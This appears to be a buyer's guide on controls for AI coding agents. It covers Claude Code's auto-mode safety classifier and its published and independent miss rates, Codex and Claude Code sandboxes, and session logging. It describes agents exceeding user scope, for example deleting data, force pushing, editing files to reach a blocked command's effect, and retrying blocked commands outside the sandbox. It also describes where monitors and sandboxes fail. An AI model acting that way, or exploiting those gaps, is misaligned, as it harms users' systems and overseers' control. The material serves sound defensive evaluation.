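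Anthropic describes these inputs only for checks that Claude Code requests itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now check the actions as part of the main model's response. A buyer should ask which inputs that check receives.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually gets the name of the rule and looks for a safer approach. The user can see the blocked action in a list and approve it there. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

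A developer can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push until I've reviewed this", and the classifier treats the instruction as a reason to block. But Claude Code summarises long sessions to save space, and the instruction can be lost. Summarising doesn't remove ask or deny rules.

### Anthropic's own figures

In March, Anthropic published three error rates for auto mode, all from its own tests. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company.

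The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of the three to accidents like PocketOS's, because it comes from real agents exceeding what real users wanted. It is also the least certain, based on nine misses in 52 cases. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the published one from sampling error alone.

The 52 cases include only actions that somebody noticed, and subtler ones may be harder for the classifier to catch too. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the quick filter and to compare designs, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new cases.

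In most of the missed actions Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. Anthropic said it had not found a change to the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

The August figures are much better. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of 1,053 testers whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. At one point, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

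Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic. After the change, auto mode caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen.

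Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. The testers wrote 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode.

If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% at 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario are likely to turn out similarly. If every scenario gave the same result each time, the test would amount to 72 observations, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The real limit is between these two figures, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

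The result also provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted almost every attack on their own, leaving very little for auto mode to stop. In bypass mode, without additional safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded on average. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if each of the three models faced all 720.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop certain attacks through malicious software packages and would rather keep harmful tools and data out of the agent's reach.

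### Independent tests with unclear requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in which an agent cancels jobs, restarts services, or cleans up old files or branches. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves out something important, such as which targets the agent may touch. An answer key lists the permitted targets.

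The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Some of these went beyond the scope set by the answer key, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Part of the problem was that the classifier never reviews edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. Ji and colleagues found that agents sometimes edited a file to get the same effect as running a command. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed, missing 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocking 31.9% of the permitted ones.

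In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the tasks with a recent version of Claude Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They counted only actions that went to the classifier, so their figures are comparable with the 70.3% but not the 81.0%. The classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). With so few actions, they found no significant evidence that the classifier could tell the two groups apart.

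The 95% interval for 13 in 24 is roughly 35% to 72%, which includes the April rate, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance. The classifier's verdicts also varied when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions in two later rounds. It missed 10 in the first and 16 in the second. A vendor demonstration that blocks a dangerous action once is therefore weak evidence that the action will be blocked reliably.

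Codex's checker approved 93% of the out-of-scope actions its own agent proposed, and Qwen Code's approved 80%, so Claude Code was not unusually bad. Claude Code's agent also proposed fewer such actions than the other two. Thirteen of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with a change that the answer key forbade.

When Yang and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only that user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this, so no checker could reliably have applied that limit.

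When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's misses on the same 24 actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. This is the most useful result for a customer because developers can write such a sentence themselves. It is probably a best case, though, because the researchers took each sentence from the answer key, and a hurried developer may leave something out.

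Using a better classifier model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't solve the problem. It appeared to cut the misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to answer in the slower review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, compared with 23 for the normal model.

The researchers also tested the effect of hiding command results, using a separate procedure based on Qwen Code's checker. Even with the scope stated, models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't see the results of earlier commands, compared with 4% when they could. Anthropic hides results to protect the classifier from prompt injection, but this makes it harder for the classifier to tell whose job the agent is about to cancel. Yang and colleagues didn't test injected text in the checker's inputs, so their study doesn't show whether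 including the results would be worth the risk.

### Why the miss rates differ

| Test | Who ran it | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, March | Anthropic | 52 that employees refused or somebody flagged | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks, March | Anthropic | 1,000 generated attempts | 5.7% |
| Changed prompts, August | Anthropic, with a research vendor | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
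| Prompt injection, published in August | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | No attack succeeded |
| AmPermBench, April | Ji and colleagues | Out-of-scope actions, including file edits | 81.0% |
| AmPermBench, November | Yang and colleagues | 24 out-of-scope actions that the classifier reviewed | 54% |

These rates don't contradict each other. The commands in the August study looked dangerous on a careful reading. In AmPermBench, a command may look ordinary, and whether it is dangerous depends on who owns the target. The prompt injection test measured whether an attack on the whole system succeeded, and an attack can fail because the agent ignores it. The classifier also changed between March and November. Anthropic's tests can't provide the miss rate for vague requests about shared systems, and the AmPermBench rates would greatly overstate the misses for a team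 that rarely makes such requests.

A buyer should use the rate from the test that most resembles its own work and then estimate how many misses to expect:

expected misses = dangerous attempts × false-negative rate

Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a year. At 17%, about 17 get through, or 9 to 30 using the interval of 9% to 30%. At 81%, 81 get through. Even with only four independent attempts, a 17% rate means the chance that at least one succeeds is about 53% (1 − 0.83⁴).

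The number of dangerous attempts is harder to find, and none of these studies reports it for an ordinary company. A customer can estimate it from its own blocked actions. If a reviewer judges that 25 of last month's blocks were correct, and the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, the agents made about 25 ÷ 0.83 = 30 dangerous attempts, and roughly five got through. This estimate leaves out file edits and any other actions the classifier doesn't check.

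The reviewer has to read the blocked actions, because a count of them can mislead. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if auto mode mistakenly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a block even if no action was dangerous.

The formula also gives every miss the same weight, though five deleted test branches may matter less than one deleted database, so the result needs to appear alongside the blast radius. The contract should separately state whether the vendor will treat a miss as a security fault and fix it.

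### What people catch and what they miss

The best argument for human approval is that a person may know things the request left out. The user in the AmPermBench example presumably knows which experiment files belong to colleagues. If the prompt showed the owner's name, that user could stop the deletion, while the classifier would have to guess the rule. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action.

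Few users seem to check permission prompts carefully. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of them, and in August that they approved 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The study of 1,053 testers is better evidence, since every tester saw a command they should have refused. It also suggests fatigue, because testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

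The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own systems, so 13.6% may be too low for a company's own staff. However, Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the modes, and a model did the grading, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

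Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so a company can't assume that developers who review code carefully also check actions carefully before approving them.

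Warnings about incidents may not help much either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but the result gives little support for training as the main remedy for approval fatigue.

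People do pay attention to some requests. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans are probably easier to judge than one command among dozens because they appear less often and explain what the agent intends to do. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

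Restoring a prompt for every command would therefore be the wrong response to the classifier's errors. In Anthropic's study, testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Frequent prompts can also drive people to switch off the checks. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which has neither a classifier nor routine prompts. Administrators can disable that mode in managed settings, and most should do so except on isolated machines.

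It is better to use auto mode for routine work and reserve prompts for the few actions that could cause widespread damage. Claude Code supports this through ask rules, which apply before the classifier and force a prompt even in auto mode. A company might require a prompt for pushes, deployments and any command that reaches production, and use deny rules for actions that no agent should ever take. Developers are more likely to read prompts if they see two a day than if they see fifty.

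Developers should also state the permitted scope in their requests, because this helped a lot in Yang and colleagues' tests. A scope statement is still a written rule, even when a classifier checks it, so it doesn't reduce the blast radius.

### Questions about permission design

| Question | Evidence to request | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which permission mode does a new session start in for each plan, interface and version we'll use, and how will you warn us before that changes? | A new session in each interface, and a written commitment to notify administrators | "Developers can choose the mode that suits them." |
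| Which actions run without review by either a person or the classifier? | The full decision order, and a log of a test task showing which actions the classifier reviewed | "Our AI checks every risky action." |
| How many dangerous actions did the classifier miss, out of how many, and who decided which ones were dangerous? | Counts for the current version, results from repeated runs, and a test on vague requests like ours | "It blocks 89% of dangerous commands." |
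| Can we force a prompt for some actions and forbid others, so that no developer can override the rule? | An ask rule and a deny rule in managed settings, tested from a developer's account in every available mode | "You can describe your policies to the classifier." |
| What happens in an unattended run if the classifier keeps blocking actions or gives no verdict? | A test run that triggers both conditions, with its log | "The agent will find a safer way to finish the task." |

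## OpenAI Codex's sandbox: what limits an action once it runs

A person or a classifier decides whether a command may start. If that decision is wrong, the damage depends on what the command can reach while it runs. A sandbox limits that reach without judging the command. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes file and network limits that the user controls on macOS, Linux and Windows. These limits supplement OpenAI's work on training and alignment, which Bolin calls the foundation of its approach to agent safety.

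### The sandbox and the approval policy

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates two settings. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, such as where it can write and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask, for example before a command leaves the sandbox.

| Sandbox mode | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Codex can read files but needs approval to edit them | Off |
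| `workspace-write` | Commands can also write in the project folder and temporary folders | Off unless the customer turns it on |
| `danger-full-access` | No sandbox limits | No sandbox limits |

Codex has three common approval policies. Under `untrusted`, it asks before running anything outside a set of commands it treats as safe. Under `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask, but the sandbox still applies. An agent that never asks can therefore be tightly confined, as when a company runs Codex in `read-only` mode to answer questions about its code. Combining `never` with `danger-full-access` is dangerous because it removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox.

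Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` in folders under version control and `read-only` in other folders. Even in a writable project, Codex keeps git's data and the project's Codex settings read-only, so a sandboxed command can't rewrite the repository's history or loosen those settings.

The default is much less strict about reading, and OpenAI says commands can read files almost anywhere on the machine. With these defaults, PocketOS's agent could still have read the stray Railway token, but its request to Railway would have needed approval. Administrators can block reading of particular files, such as login keys and `.env` files, which often hold passwords. On native Windows, that rule covers only Codex's own file tools, so a shell command can still read the files.

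### A package install under both controls

Suppose the agent fixing the invoice dates tries to run `npm install` to add a date library. Codex checks whether the customer has a rule for commands that begin this way. An administrator's rule can forbid the command or require Codex to prompt the user. If no rule applies, Codex starts the command inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, package managers and test runners inherit the sandbox's limits, so the limits also apply to any script the package runs during installation.

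npm can write to the project folder, but it can't download the library because the network is off. Under `on-request`, Codex asks the developer to approve network access. The customer can instead send such requests to a reviewer agent, which OpenAI calls Auto-review, like Cursor's feature. It checks only actions that already need approval, so a command that stays inside the sandbox gets no review. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, checks most shell commands. Under `never`, the install simply fails and Codex has to manage without the library.

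If approving the request lets the install run outside the sandbox, the package's script also runs there, with the developer's ordinary access. A company that installs packages every day would do better to allow the package registry in advance. npm could then download the library from inside the sandbox without a prompt, and the script still couldn't write outside the project or contact other hosts.

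Allowing commands to reach only listed domains takes two settings, and it's easy to get only one of them right. Setting `network_access` to true gives commands unrestricted outbound access unless the customer also turns on `network_proxy`, which limits them to those domains and is off by default. Turning on `network_proxy` alone has no effect.

Codex can still search the web while the network is off. By default, its search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but recommends treating the results as untrusted.

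In Codex's cloud version, the setup phase would normally have installed the library already. Commands run in a container that OpenAI manages, so they can't reach files on the developer's laptop. But they may still be able to reach the company's internal systems. Tailscale, which sells private networking software, says Codex cloud can connect to a customer's own tools through that software. A company that makes this connection should add those tools to the agent's permission scope.

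### What enforces the limits on each platform

Codex relies on the operating system to enforce the sandbox, so its strength varies between machines. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the differences.

| Platform | What enforces the sandbox | If it can't enforce the chosen limits |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system | Codex refuses to run the command |
| Linux, including Linux inside Windows (WSL2) | Bubblewrap, which restricts the files and networks a program can reach, and seccomp, which restricts its requests to the operating system | Codex refuses limits it can't support; if bubblewrap is missing, it warns the user and tries a bundled helper |
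| Windows, `elevated` mode | Separate low-privilege accounts, file permissions and firewall rules | Codex refuses limits it can't support |
| Windows, `unelevated` mode | A fallback with weaker network isolation | Codex refuses limits it can't support |

In the Linux entry, OpenAI promises a warning if the bundled helper can't work either, but doesn't say whether Codex then runs commands without a sandbox. A buyer with Linux machines should test this.

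Docker containers can also block the features the Linux sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests using the container as the boundary and switching off Codex's sandbox inside it. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, so the container should hold as little as possible.

OpenAI is replacing the sandbox modes with permission profiles, which were in beta in July. A profile combines file and network rules, so a company can make the project writable while keeping its `.env` files unreadable. If an old `sandbox_mode` setting remains in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex uses it instead of the default profile, unless administrators have set a list of allowed profiles. A company moving to profiles should search for leftover settings before relying on the new rules.

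### What administrators can lock

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which developers can't override, from managed defaults, which only set the starting values for each session. If a company puts `workspace-write` in the managed defaults, a developer can still switch to full access during the session.

Requirements can restrict most of the settings that matter here:

- the sandbox modes and approval policies that developers may choose
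- the network domains that commands may contact, and whether web search is live
- the files that Codex may not read
- the MCP servers that developers may enable
- commands that Codex must refuse or must ask about
- features such as browser and computer use.

When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI requires it to run inside the sandbox, doesn't give it open-ended network access, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. These controls are a reasonable starting point for a buyer, who should write down the reason for any looser setup.

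Codex can also fail to receive a company's requirements. Companies on a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise plan can set them in the cloud, and Codex downloads them when a developer signs in. OpenAI says that if the download fails and the machine has no valid saved copy, Codex continues without them. A new laptop could therefore start with no company policy. This behaviour may differ between the command-line tool and the app, so a buyer should test both. Administrators can also install a requirements file on each machine, and Codex uses it for any setting the cloud version leaves unset.

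### How Claude Code's sandbox differs

Like Codex, Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and its sandbox allows reading across most of the machine by default. The important differences are in when the sandbox applies. This comparison draws on Anthropic's *Sandboxing* and the newer *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Is it on by default? | Yes, for local commands | No; a developer or administrator has to turn it on |
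| What happens if it can't start? | Depends on the platform, as above | Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, unless the customer sets `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` |
| What falls outside it? | Connectors, MCP servers, browser and computer use, and approved exceptions | Built-in file tools, MCP servers, hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session), computer use, and commands the customer excludes |
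| Can the agent retry a blocked command outside it? | Yes, if the approval policy allows it and the request gets approval | Yes, through the normal permission process, unless the customer sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false |

Showing a warning and then running commands without the sandbox is a poor default for a company that relies on it. Anthropic says that Ubuntu Linux 24.04 and later blocks bubblewrap, which the sandbox needs, until somebody changes a security setting. A company could turn on the sandbox for every developer and still have a group of laptops running commands outside it. In an unattended run, probably nobody would see the warning. Customers that rely on the sandbox should set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true.

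The retry option is useful for tools that can't run in a sandbox, such as Docker. But retries go through the normal permission process, so in auto mode the classifier, with the error rates described earlier, may decide whether a command runs outside the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents this. Commands that the customer has excluded from the sandbox still run outside it, so the list of exclusions should be short.

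Turning on the sandbox can also remove prompts that a company expects. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking, and ask rules apply only to commands that can't run in the sandbox. If the sandbox can reach the code host, the agent may push without a prompt. A company that wants a prompt before every push can use the sandbox's regular permissions mode, or a deny rule if the agent should never push.

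Developers can loosen some of the company's limits. Claude Code combines the lists of writable folders from all settings files, so a developer can add a folder to the administrator's list. Administrators can prevent such additions for network domains and for exceptions to unreadable folders by using settings that accept only the company's own entries.

In both products, a local MCP server is a separate program that runs with its own access. Codex always asks before a connector call labelled as destructive, but this protection depends on the connector's publisher labelling the call correctly. A customer can put a local server in a separate sandbox. Anthropic publishes its sandbox program for this purpose, and Bolin includes an example using Codex's sandbox.

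### What a sandbox cannot judge

A sandbox checks which file a command tries to open or which host it tries to contact. It doesn't check what the user intended or what a valid request will do once it reaches the host. Suppose a company allows its hosting provider's domain so that the agent can read server logs. A request to delete the database goes to the same domain and may carry the same token. The sandbox would allow both requests, so a token as powerful as PocketOS's is still dangerous inside a well-configured sandbox.

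Claude Code's network filter, for example, allows or blocks connections by host name and doesn't examine the contents of encrypted connections. A customer can add its own proxy to decrypt and filter the traffic, but someone then has to specify which requests to block. Using a credential that can only read logs is simpler and safer.

According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, customers can store network secrets that the agent in a Claude Code cloud session can use but not see. This makes it harder for the agent to leak a secret, but the agent can still use it for whatever the receiving service permits.

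Lists of allowed domains have a similar weakness. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leave the company. Customers of Copilot cloud agent should check the default list in GitHub's firewall and remove hosts they don't need. They should also ask GitHub whether the firewall covers MCP servers and setup steps as well as the commands the agent runs.

Files that the agent writes can cause harm later, because a developer or another program may run them outside the sandbox.

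### What confinement costs in completed work

Developers may resist a sandbox because they expect the agent to finish fewer tasks. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation with twelve combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 9,612 scored runs.

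At the open level, the agent ran as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine, and had unrestricted network access. The middle level removed only root access. The strictest level also restricted writing to a small set of folders and network access to 205 domains, a list adapted from the default for Claude Code's cloud sessions. The operating system enforced the limits, and the agents had no information about them in advance.

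At the strictest level, every combination's task success rate was 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points lower than at the open level, and its running cost was 16.0% to 167.3% higher. The table shows the combinations at the ends of these ranges.

| Model and harness | Fall in success rate | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 7.1 points | 167.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 18.3 points | 21.4% |
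| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 18.0 points | 16.0% |

Grok 4.5 lost the least work but became the most expensive to confine. Running all 89 tasks once cost $46.20 at the open level and $123.49 at the strictest. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the cost rose only from $13.28 to $15.41. A buyer who compares products on an ordinary, unrestricted benchmark could easily choose the wrong one for a locked-down environment. However, each task was attempted only three times, so small differences between products mean little.

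These figures probably overstate how much a sandbox would lower an agent's success rate at a typical company. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest rules. On the other 82, the average success rate was 72.5% at the open level, 66.9% without root access and 65.1% at the strictest level. Most of the drop came from removing root access, which an agent on a developer's laptop often doesn't have anyway. The additional limits on files, network and privileges lowered the rate by only another 1.8 points.

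The agents in the study also had nobody to ask for an exception, so when a download was blocked, they had to find another way or fail. In Codex's default setup, a developer could approve the download in a few seconds.

Restrictions rarely made the agents give up early. When they failed, it was usually because they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times at both the open and the strictest level on each of two tasks. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks under the strictest level, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling its tools from source code. The success rate held at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. A company that confines its agents should limit spending and time for each task.

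The most useful finding for a buyer is that the losses were predictable. The benchmark includes a working solution for each task, and on the 50 tasks where that solution still worked under the strictest rules, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks where the researchers had to write a new solution that complied with the rules, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

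A company can make a similar prediction by running its existing build and test scripts inside the sandbox without an agent. If a script fails because it needs a blocked host or a missing tool, an agent will probably struggle at the same point. The company can allow that host or install the tool before the pilot, which should recover much of the lost work.

The study covers a single benchmark and measures only what the restrictions cost. It doesn't test how well they prevent harm.

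### Harmless tests for a pilot

Before each run in their study, Davidovich and colleagues checked that forbidden operations failed and permitted ones still worked. If not, they discarded the machine and started again. A buyer can run the same checks in an afternoon on a test machine with no real credentials.

The test should run a fixed command and not rely on the model's willingness to try it. If a tester asks the agent to write to a forbidden folder and it declines, the sandbox hasn't been tested. In Codex, the `codex sandbox` command runs any program under the sandbox's limits. For other products, the tester can put the command in a small script and ask the agent to run it.

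1. **Run the project's normal tests.** They should pass. If they don't, the developers will soon want to turn the sandbox off.
2. **Write a file outside the project.** Try to create an empty file called `sandbox-test.txt` in the home folder, then check from an ordinary terminal whether it exists. Don't use a temporary folder, because Codex allows writing there. Repeat the test through a script that starts a second program, since the limits should apply to that program too.
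3. **Contact an unapproved domain.** Request `https://example.com`, a site reserved for examples, and check that the request fails. Then request an approved domain and check that it works. If both fail, the machine may simply be offline.
4. **Start with a sandbox component missing.** Remove bubblewrap from a disposable Linux machine, start the product normally and repeat the file test from inside a session. A warning isn't enough to pass. Either the product refuses to run the command or the file doesn't appear. Codex may pass by using its bundled helper, so repeat the test on a machine that blocks user namespaces, the Linux feature the helper needs.

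During tests 2 and 3, the tester should refuse any request to run the command outside the sandbox and note whether the agent tries again. There may be nobody to refuse such a request in an unattended run, so the buyer should also repeat both tests unattended.

The record should include the product version, the operating system, the settings in force and the output of each test. The sandbox works differently on Windows, so a pass on macOS isn't evidence about how it performs there. A company needs separate results for each kind of developer machine it uses.

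### Questions about enforcement

| Question | Evidence to request | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default on every operating system we use, and what enforces it on each? | The default settings for each platform, and a blocked write outside the project on each | "All commands run in a secure environment." |
| What happens if the sandbox or our company policy can't load? | A session started with a component missing and another with the policy unavailable, with the output of both | "The user sees a warning." |
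| Which tools, hooks and connectors run outside the sandbox, and what limits each of them? | A complete list, with the control that applies to each item | "The agent is fully sandboxed." |
| Can the agent retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, who approves that, and can we forbid it? | The managed setting that forbids it, tested from a developer's account | "The agent asks when it needs more access." |
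| How much work does the agent complete under our restrictions, and at what cost? | Results on our own tasks with the restrictions on and off, including failures and spending | "Sandboxing has minimal performance impact." |

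## Session logs in three products: what is recorded and who can change it

A sandbox limits what a command can do, but it doesn't record why the agent ran it. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up old branches in the company's billing repository. The next morning, a colleague finds that a branch with two weeks of unmerged work has disappeared from GitHub. The company can use only the records it was already keeping to determine whether the agent deleted the branch, who allowed the deletion and which control to fix.

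### What a complete record contains

A complete record of one action has seven fields.

| Field | Entry for the deleted branch | What the company can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Tidy up the old branches" | Whether the agent went beyond what Priya asked |
| The content that prompted the action | A list of branches and their last commit dates | Whether the agent made a mistake or followed injected instructions |
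| The exact command | `git push origin --delete invoice-rounding` | What to restore |
| The approver | Priya, an allow rule or a classifier | Which control let the command through |
| The credential | Priya's GitHub login | Which access to narrow |
| The result | GitHub confirmed the deletion | Whether the command worked |
| The versions of the model and settings | The model, the product version and the permission rules in force | Whether the same thing could happen today |

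No single record in Claude Code contains all seven, so a company has to combine several.

### Claude Code's four records

Claude Code saves each session as a transcript on the developer's machine. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the guide to an open-source tool that collects these files, they contain the prompts, the agent's replies, and the inputs and results of its tools in full.

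A company can also have Claude Code send events to the company's log system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes these events, which this section calls telemetry.

The third record is the set of session transcripts that a company's reviewers can download from Anthropic through the Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, Anthropic builds them from the requests that reach its servers, so nothing has to be installed on the laptop.

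The fourth is the administrator's audit log. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists the events this log contains, such as sign-ins, invitations, and new or deleted chats and projects. Commands run by an agent are not on the list. A vendor could truthfully say that it provides audit logs even though they would contain nothing about Priya's branch.

| | Local transcript | Telemetry | Compliance API | Audit log |
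|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | All | All, if the company runs a log collector | Enterprise, in beta for Claude Code sessions | Enterprise |
| On by default? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Delay | None | About five seconds | Usually minutes | Until the export arrives by email |
| Retention | 30 days by default | The company decides | Six years by default; at most 30 days under the HIPAA configuration | An export covers the last 180 days |
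| Includes the command? | Yes | Only if the company turns this on | Yes, but long commands are cut short by default | No |

The Compliance API doesn't return Claude Code sessions that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console or that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It also leaves out sessions covered by a zero data retention agreement and Claude Code's own cloud sessions. Anthropic says in its security documentation that it logs all operations in these cloud sessions for compliance and audit purposes. A buyer should ask how customers can obtain those logs.

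Anthropic captures local sessions only while the Compliance API is on. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, warns that sessions missed while the API is off cannot be added later. A company should therefore turn the API on before the pilot starts.

Even when a session is captured, the transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning, the system prompt and the configuration of connectors. Anthropic points out that it also shows only what the model asked for and received, which may differ from what happened on the machine. If a test script deleted the branch, the transcript might show only `npm test` and whatever the script printed. Telemetry has the same limitation. To see what the script did, the company would need another source, such as security software that records every program running on the laptop.

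A company that downloads transcripts on a schedule should make each time window overlap the previous one by a few minutes. Otherwise it can permanently miss a session that Anthropic was still processing during the earlier download.

### What the telemetry leaves out

With the default settings, the telemetry for the deleted branch would show that Priya's session ran a shell command, that the command succeeded and how long it took. It would not include the command or her request. Administrators can add the command by setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` and the request by setting `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS`. Without the first setting, a call to a connector the customer added appears only as `mcp_tool`, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the call went to an issue tracker or a database.

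The ordinary events contain only the size of a command's output. To capture the text, a company has to use a tracing feature that is still in beta or save a copy of every exchange with the model.

The weakest field is the one that records who or what approved an action. Anthropic uses separate values for a person approving an action once, approving it permanently or refusing it, and another for a decision by the customer's own script. Every other automatic decision is recorded as `config`, and the event doesn't show whether it came from an allow rule, a managed setting, the permission mode or an approval earlier in the session.

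None of the documented values is specific to the classifier, so its approvals presumably appear as `config` too. Because auto mode is now the default, the approver entry for most shell commands may not show whether the company's own rule or the classifier allowed them. If the classifier wrongly allowed the deletion, the company might waste time rewriting an unrelated permission rule.

Telemetry records an event each time the permission mode changes, so a session that starts in auto mode and stays there produces none. To narrow down a `config` entry, the company needs its own dated records of the managed settings and the starting mode.

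The telemetry doesn't fully identify the credential either. It records the developer's Claude account but has no field for the GitHub login or database token that a command used. Claude Code has no separate account. When a session uses an API key or another company's cloud, the event also lacks the developer's email address and has only a random identifier for that installation. Administrators can add each developer's identity through managed settings.

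Every event includes the product version, and a shared prompt identifier links each command to the model requests around it. With command details turned on, the telemetry also records when the agent asked to run a command outside the sandbox. It is useful to search for these requests every week.

### Whether Anthropic still excludes Cowork

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, is on by default for most organisations that buy Claude, so a company may be running it alongside Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* said that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork activity. It advised organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

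That exclusion no longer applies to the Compliance API. Anthropic's current help article, *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, says the API captures Cowork sessions in the web, desktop and mobile apps. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the coverage as a beta for Enterprise customers.

Audit logs in the narrow sense seem to have changed little. The published list of audit events still has no entry for a Cowork session, and the current article doesn't say that data exports now include Cowork. Team customers, who don't get these transcripts, still have to rely on telemetry, which Anthropic says does not replace audit logging.

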